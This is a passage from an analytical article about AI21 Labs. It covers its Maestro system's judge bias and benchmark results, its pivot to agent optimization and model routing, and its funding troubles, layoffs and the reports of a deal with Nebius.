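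The judge had apparently learned to associate tidy code with correct code in general. Memorized answers were another plausible explanation for the bias, because OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. But the bias persisted on newer problems that the model had not seen in training. AI21's developers then reduced the bias by writing more detailed instructions that put correctness and completeness ahead of brevity and style.

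The judge's preference had some merit. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of projects used in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected many that passed the tests, and code quality was among the reasons they could record. A fix should be good enough to merge, but it has to work first, and running the tests is a better way to check that than asking a model.

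AI21 deserves credit for publishing the problem, and its remedy shows how much depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Customers have less control over that wording than AI21's developers do, because the documented settings let them write the requirements but not the general instructions on how the judge should weigh one quality against another.

### How much is left to repair

AI21 chose GPT-4o for its headline figures, and that model soon looked dated. In April 2025, a month after Maestro's launch, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced major gains over GPT-4o in following instructions. By June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed an inexpensive Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at 91.9% on IFEval, the same score reported for GPT-4o with Maestro. IFEval can be scored in more than one way, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable,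 but on this test a buyer could apparently match Maestro's 2025 result by choosing a newer model.

Models have also become much better at handling long lists of instructions. The IFScale test asks a model to write a business report that includes a large number of specified keywords. Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in 2026, and Voss's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports roughly a tenfold improvement in a year. The new leaders included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older models had struggled beyond 200 to 300 instructions at once, which is still far more than Maestro's limit of ten.

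But including a keyword is among the easiest instructions to follow, and models score lower on harder ones. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* uses 58 kinds of constraint chosen to be unfamiliar to models, and the top score in June 2026 was 83.3%. Surge AI, which sells training and evaluation data and so benefits from hard tests, says leading models have largely mastered simple, separate constraints. Its newer test has 75 prompts with about 21 scoring criteria each, many of which depend on one another. These prompts are closer to the instructions professionals give, and checking the criteria one at a time, as Maestro does, may miss the dependencies.

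Small error rates still add up over a list of requirements, as they do over an agent's steps. If a model meets each of ten requirements 98% of the time and failures are independent, only 82% of its answers meet all ten. Maestro can run newer models too, so better models don't make it useless, but they leave it less to fix, and each check still takes time and money. Belfer's own advice to developers was to start with the simplest system that works and add a planner only when the task needs one, and fewer tasks need one as models improve.

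The report may stay useful longer than the repairs. A bank that sends 10,000 letters wants to know which 200 broke a rule, and a better model won't provide that information. With a separate score for each requirement, staff can review only the letters that failed, or notice that one badly worded rule causes most of the failures. To rely on the scores, the bank would also have to read a sample of the letters that passed, because the judge's worst mistakes will be among them.

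## Agent optimization and the end of model sales

As better models became available, Maestro had fewer answers to repair, but customers had more models to choose from. In 2026 AI21 recast the system as a tool for making such choices. A company building an agent has to choose a model, the tools the agent may use, a strategy (such as answering at once or drafting and revising) and the number of attempts. Agent optimization is the search for the combination with the best trade-off between quality, cost and speed.

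Ten models, four sets of tools, five strategies and one to five attempts make 1,000 configurations. Testing each on 100 tasks at 25 cents a task would cost $25,000, and the company would have to repeat much of the work whenever a new model came out. In AI21's alternative, described in Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* (2026), Maestro learns to predict each configuration's cost and chance of success, then runs simulations to find the best combination.

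Software can predict a success rate without running any tasks. Suppose a model costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts, at least one should succeed 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time. The real success rate will be lower, because attempts often share the same mistake and the checker may pick a wrong answer even when another attempt is correct. Records of past runs can show the size of the difference.

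### A frontier with three configurations

The figures in this example are invented.

| Configuration | Tasks done correctly | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one attempt | 70% | 2 cents | 5 seconds |
| Cheap model, three attempts and a check | 84% | 8 cents | 30 seconds |
| Expensive model, one attempt | 82% | 20 cents | 10 seconds |

Three attempts with the cheap model give better results for less money than the expensive model, so there is no reason to choose the expensive model if only quality and cost matter. The Pareto frontier, the set of options that no alternative beats on one measure without being worse on another, then consists of one attempt and three attempts with the cheap model. If time matters too, the expensive model is also on the frontier, because it is faster than three cheap attempts and more accurate than one.

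A customer still has to choose a point on the frontier. With a limit of 5 cents per task, the only option is a single cheap attempt. Without a limit, the choice depends on how much a failure costs. Three cheap attempts cost 6 cents more per task than one and prevent 14 failures per hundred tasks, so they are worthwhile if a failure costs more than about 43 cents.

### Tests on research agents

AI21 tried this approach on deep-research agents, which search many documents and write up what they find. *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank*, a company post by Amnon Morag from April 2026, describes tuning such agents on two benchmarks. In BrowseComp-Plus, an agent looks for answers in a fixed collection of human-checked documents. *DeepResearch Bench* grades the long reports that agents write for 100 doctoral-level research tasks.

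Chen and colleagues (2026) designed BrowseComp-Plus to separate the effect of the search tool from that of the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an old keyword-matching method. With a newer search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed fewer searches. This 14-point gain from changing one component is good independent support for AI21's premise that the configuration matters.

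Morag's search covered models, agent designs, ways of using extra computation, and loops for critiquing and repairing answers. The checking cycle that AI21 had marketed as the core of Maestro a year earlier was now one option among several, to be used where the benefit justified it. The search produced a frontier of configurations with different trade-offs. A team could choose one, and Maestro could change it later if the team's limits changed.

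Success on a fixed collection of documents may not carry over to other work. In *Introducing Sailboxes, the ideal cloud environment for long-horizon AI agents*, Sail Research argued that brute force was the way to win BrowseComp-Plus, because the answer must be in the collection and enough parallel computing can search all of it. A company could search a modest archive this way, but not the web.

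In June, AI21 reported a higher score on a successor test, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), which draws its grading criteria from reports by experts. The test has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, according to *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) from Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs. AI21 took the reports of the agents ranked 7th to 13th, none of which had scored above 45, and merged them in pairs until one report remained. The merged reports scored 64.38, the top result on the leaderboard.

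This is a clever use of mediocre agents, which evidently find different facts. But a customer would have to run seven agents and pay for six merges to get one report, so the method suits a takeover study better than a routine query. The test also helps the method's score by giving a lot of weight to how many of the experts' facts a report contains.

Another June result cost less to obtain. Coding agents usually read a project's files for background before they write a fix. AI21 had them attempt the fix first, then used those attempts to choose which files to read. It reported solving 60.9% of the problems on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, without raising costs.

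In August AI21 turned to the checker, which had been Maestro's weak point. Plushcap (2026) describes a verifier that AI21 trained on 6,000 proposed answers with verdicts. It does its own searches and rejects answers it can't support. A high-end setup with this verifier scored 92.9% at a much lower cost than Anthropic's Opus, and a setup using only open models scored 77.0% at 1.7 cents per question. The samples had only 100 questions, so the margin of error on the second score is about 8 points either way. When AI21 moved the verifier to BrowseComp-Plus, it missed more of the correct answers until the developers trained it a little on the new material. A bank with unusual documents would probably need the same step.

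An optimizer also magnifies mistakes in scoring. If the judge scores tidy code above working code, as Maestro's once did, the optimizer will select the configuration that writes the tidiest code. Luck can also inflate the winner's score. If 1,000 configurations all succeed 80% of the time and each is tested on its own sample of 100 tasks, the best will probably score about 92%, but a customer who buys it will get 80%. The customer can correct for this without AI21's help by testing the winner again on fresh tasks.

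### Routers are everywhere

On 25 June 2026 AI21 introduced a router, software that sends each request to a suitable model. According to Plushcap's summary, AI21 claimed that the router cuts wasted tokens, saves substantial amounts of money and keeps up with new models without reducing quality.

Many other companies also offered model routers. In August, NVIDIA announced a free, open-source one (Briski, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard*, 2026). Stripe, the payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). OpenRouter offered 400 models and had 8 million users in May. One of its executives told Fortune that "just about every company under the sun" had launched something similar within weeks (*Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, 2026). Demand seems real, partly because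 companies fear losing access to a model they depend on, but AI21 entered this market with 70 people.

NVIDIA has published the kind of cost and accuracy figures that buyers need for its router. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, tested the router on 145 tasks that take several turns, including customer support and incident investigation. The router started each task with a small model and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 only if the small model struggled. This cost 74% less than using a frontier model throughout, but accuracy fell by about 6 points. In a separate coding test, the AI company Cognition cut the average cost by about 28% and lost 2.8 points.

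Whether the router saves money overall depends on how much a failure costs. If the frontier model costs $1 per task, the router saves 74 cents per task but causes about six more failures per hundred tasks, so it pays only when a failure costs less than about $12. Many errors in banking or medicine cost far more. The regulated customers AI21 had courted with promises of reliability therefore have the least to gain from cheap routing, although they could instead use an optimizer to find the most accurate configuration.

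The savings can also be too small to bother with. FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* plots a frontier for more than 20 research agents, using its own benchmark with a confusingly similar name. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% at 24 cents a task on its low setting and 55% at 55 cents on its high setting. Choosing the low setting would save $3,100 a year on 10,000 such tasks, hardly enough to pay for an optimizer, but $3.1 million on 10 million.

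Outside researchers support AI21's view of the problem. Columbia DAPLab's *Why your agent needs a model combo optimizer* (2026) argues that customers can gain far more by choosing the right models than providers can by running each model more efficiently. But choosing the right model isn't always enough. Princeton's leaderboard page for *HF Open Deep Research* covers one agent design with 15 models on one benchmark, and none of the runs reached the frontier of accuracy and cost.

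Some of the remedies are also free. DataRobot's *Designing Pareto-optimal GenAI workflows with syftr* presents an open-source tool that searches for the frontier with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next configuration to try. It tunes systems that answer from retrieved documents, including how they split the text and which search method they use. The optimizer in *Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) can redesign the agent's structure as well as its settings. This system comes from another company, RELAI.ai, and is unrelated to AI21's product of the same name.

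### Flat revenue and a missing $300 million

In November 2023, AI21 extended its last completed funding round to $208 million, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Press reports in 2025 said it had raised another $300 million from Google and Nvidia, but Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* (2026) revealed that the deal was never completed. That leaves a total of about $336 million raised, the figure in Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* (2026). The $636 million that Orbach reported is $300 million higher, so it almost certainly includes the uncompleted round.

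Calcalist put AI21's annual revenue at roughly $50 million, about the same as in 2023. This is an outside estimate, but it is consistent with Globes' "few tens of millions". Companies were spending heavily on AI in those years, so a supplier with flat sales was falling behind. AI21 dropped a plan to hire 100 people in 2024, and its staff shrank from 260 in 2023 to about 200 by the end of 2025.

On 30 December 2025, Calcalist reported that AI21 was in advanced talks to sell itself to Nvidia for $2 billion to $3 billion. That would have been 40 to 60 times annual revenue, or $10 million to $15 million per employee. Calcalist explained the price by saying that Nvidia wanted the researchers. Goshen told staff in an email that the company was talking to several parties, including Nvidia. Shashua told Bloomberg much the same and added that no deal was close. But AI21 then stated that it had "not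 held discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition".

Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* (2026) points out that this wording is narrow, because large technology companies now often hire a start-up's staff and license its product without buying the company. The statements can all be true if the talks were about such an arrangement or an investment. But AI21 had attributed the delay in its funding round to investment talks turning into acquisition talks, which makes the denial harder to believe.

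By April 2026 the likely buyer was Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI and was then worth $32 billion. It had recently paid up to $400 million for another Israeli start-up, Tavily, as part of a plan to offer a complete platform for agents, according to Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* (2026). Nebius's talks with AI21 also ended without a sale.

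### What Nebius paid for

On 18 May AI21 told 110 of its 180 employees they would lose their jobs. It would stop selling standalone models because they were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". A week earlier, Goshen had discussed on the podcast episode *Cerebras's IPO goes vertical, and the death of OpenClaw?* (2026) why orchestrating models, rather than making them bigger, would decide who wins business customers.

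AI21 also announced contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with large international customers, including Nebius, that would use Maestro. Wix, which had praised Maestro at its launch, agreed to base part of its activity on the system. AI21 says that Nebius is a commercial partner that will build Maestro into its cloud services, and that nobody has bought AI21.

Calcalist's sources say in *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* (2026) that Nebius is paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's team, and that many of the engineers will move into Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. AI21 denied that it had been sold but conceded that it might leave its own offices.

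The two accounts agree on the rough size of the payment but disagree about what Nebius bought, which matters a great deal for judging Maestro. If Nebius paid for software, AI21 has a large customer that examined the company closely and still wanted the product. If it paid mainly for engineers, the contract is weak evidence of demand for Maestro, and AI21 has not said how much its other customers are paying. AI21 kept publishing research through the summer, so it was not simply absorbed into Nebius, but the same engineers could have done that work at either company.

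Jamba's future is unclear. Calcalist reported that AI21 would stop developing it, while Globes wrote that the remaining staff would keep improving the language models' algorithms. Both reports could be true if AI21 keeps the models only as parts of Maestro.

In July Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board. He had co-founded another AI company, AAI, in late 2023, and it had since raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Shoham and Goshen stayed. Globes interviewed them in November and reported that AI21 had changed its business focus four times and that Nvidia had embraced a new AI21 product.

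### Why the models didn't sell

Calcalist compares AI21 with Cohere, a Canadian company that also concentrates on business customers, and with Mistral.

| | Last reported valuation | Estimated annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 | $1.4 billion (2023) | Under $50 million |
| Cohere | $7 billion | About $200 million |
| Mistral | About $14 billion | About $400 million |

The rivals' revenue figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year and so make a growing company's revenue look higher. That effect is too small to explain the gap.

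AI21 blamed the war in Israel for some of its trouble raising money. The war did disrupt work. When Calcalist interviewed Shoham in spring 2026, missiles were flying toward Tel Aviv and the offices were almost empty. The war may also have made it harder to persuade investors of a weak case, but Israeli AI companies still attracted money. AI21 had extended its last round in November 2023, a month after the war began, and investors later backed AAI, while Nvidia and Nebius bought other Israeli start-ups.

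A shortage of capital is a better explanation. Cohere has raised more than $2 billion, about six times as much as AI21, and has at least four times the revenue, so by this crude measure AI21 earned more revenue per dollar raised. Training models is expensive, and a company with $336 million could not keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic for long. However, AI21 insisted at the time that it had enough cash, and its revenue had already stopped growing when the $300 million round fell through. That gave investors a reason to hesitate, so the lack of money was partly a result of poor sales.

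Calcalist also faults AI21 for spreading itself across too many products, including Wordtune. This must have hurt a company of 200 to 260 people, and senior researchers began leaving around the time AI21 stopped developing Wordtune in April 2025. But a year of narrower focus brought no visible improvement, since revenue estimates were still about $50 million in April 2026.

The remaining possibility is weak demand. AI21 said it was building specialized systems for industries that need reliability, while its rivals sold general-purpose models. Cohere's sales show that businesses will pay a smaller developer for models, so the problem probably had more to do with what AI21 offered. Jamba used less memory on long documents, but its answers were no better than those of similar models, so most buyers could do as well with a better-known supplier.
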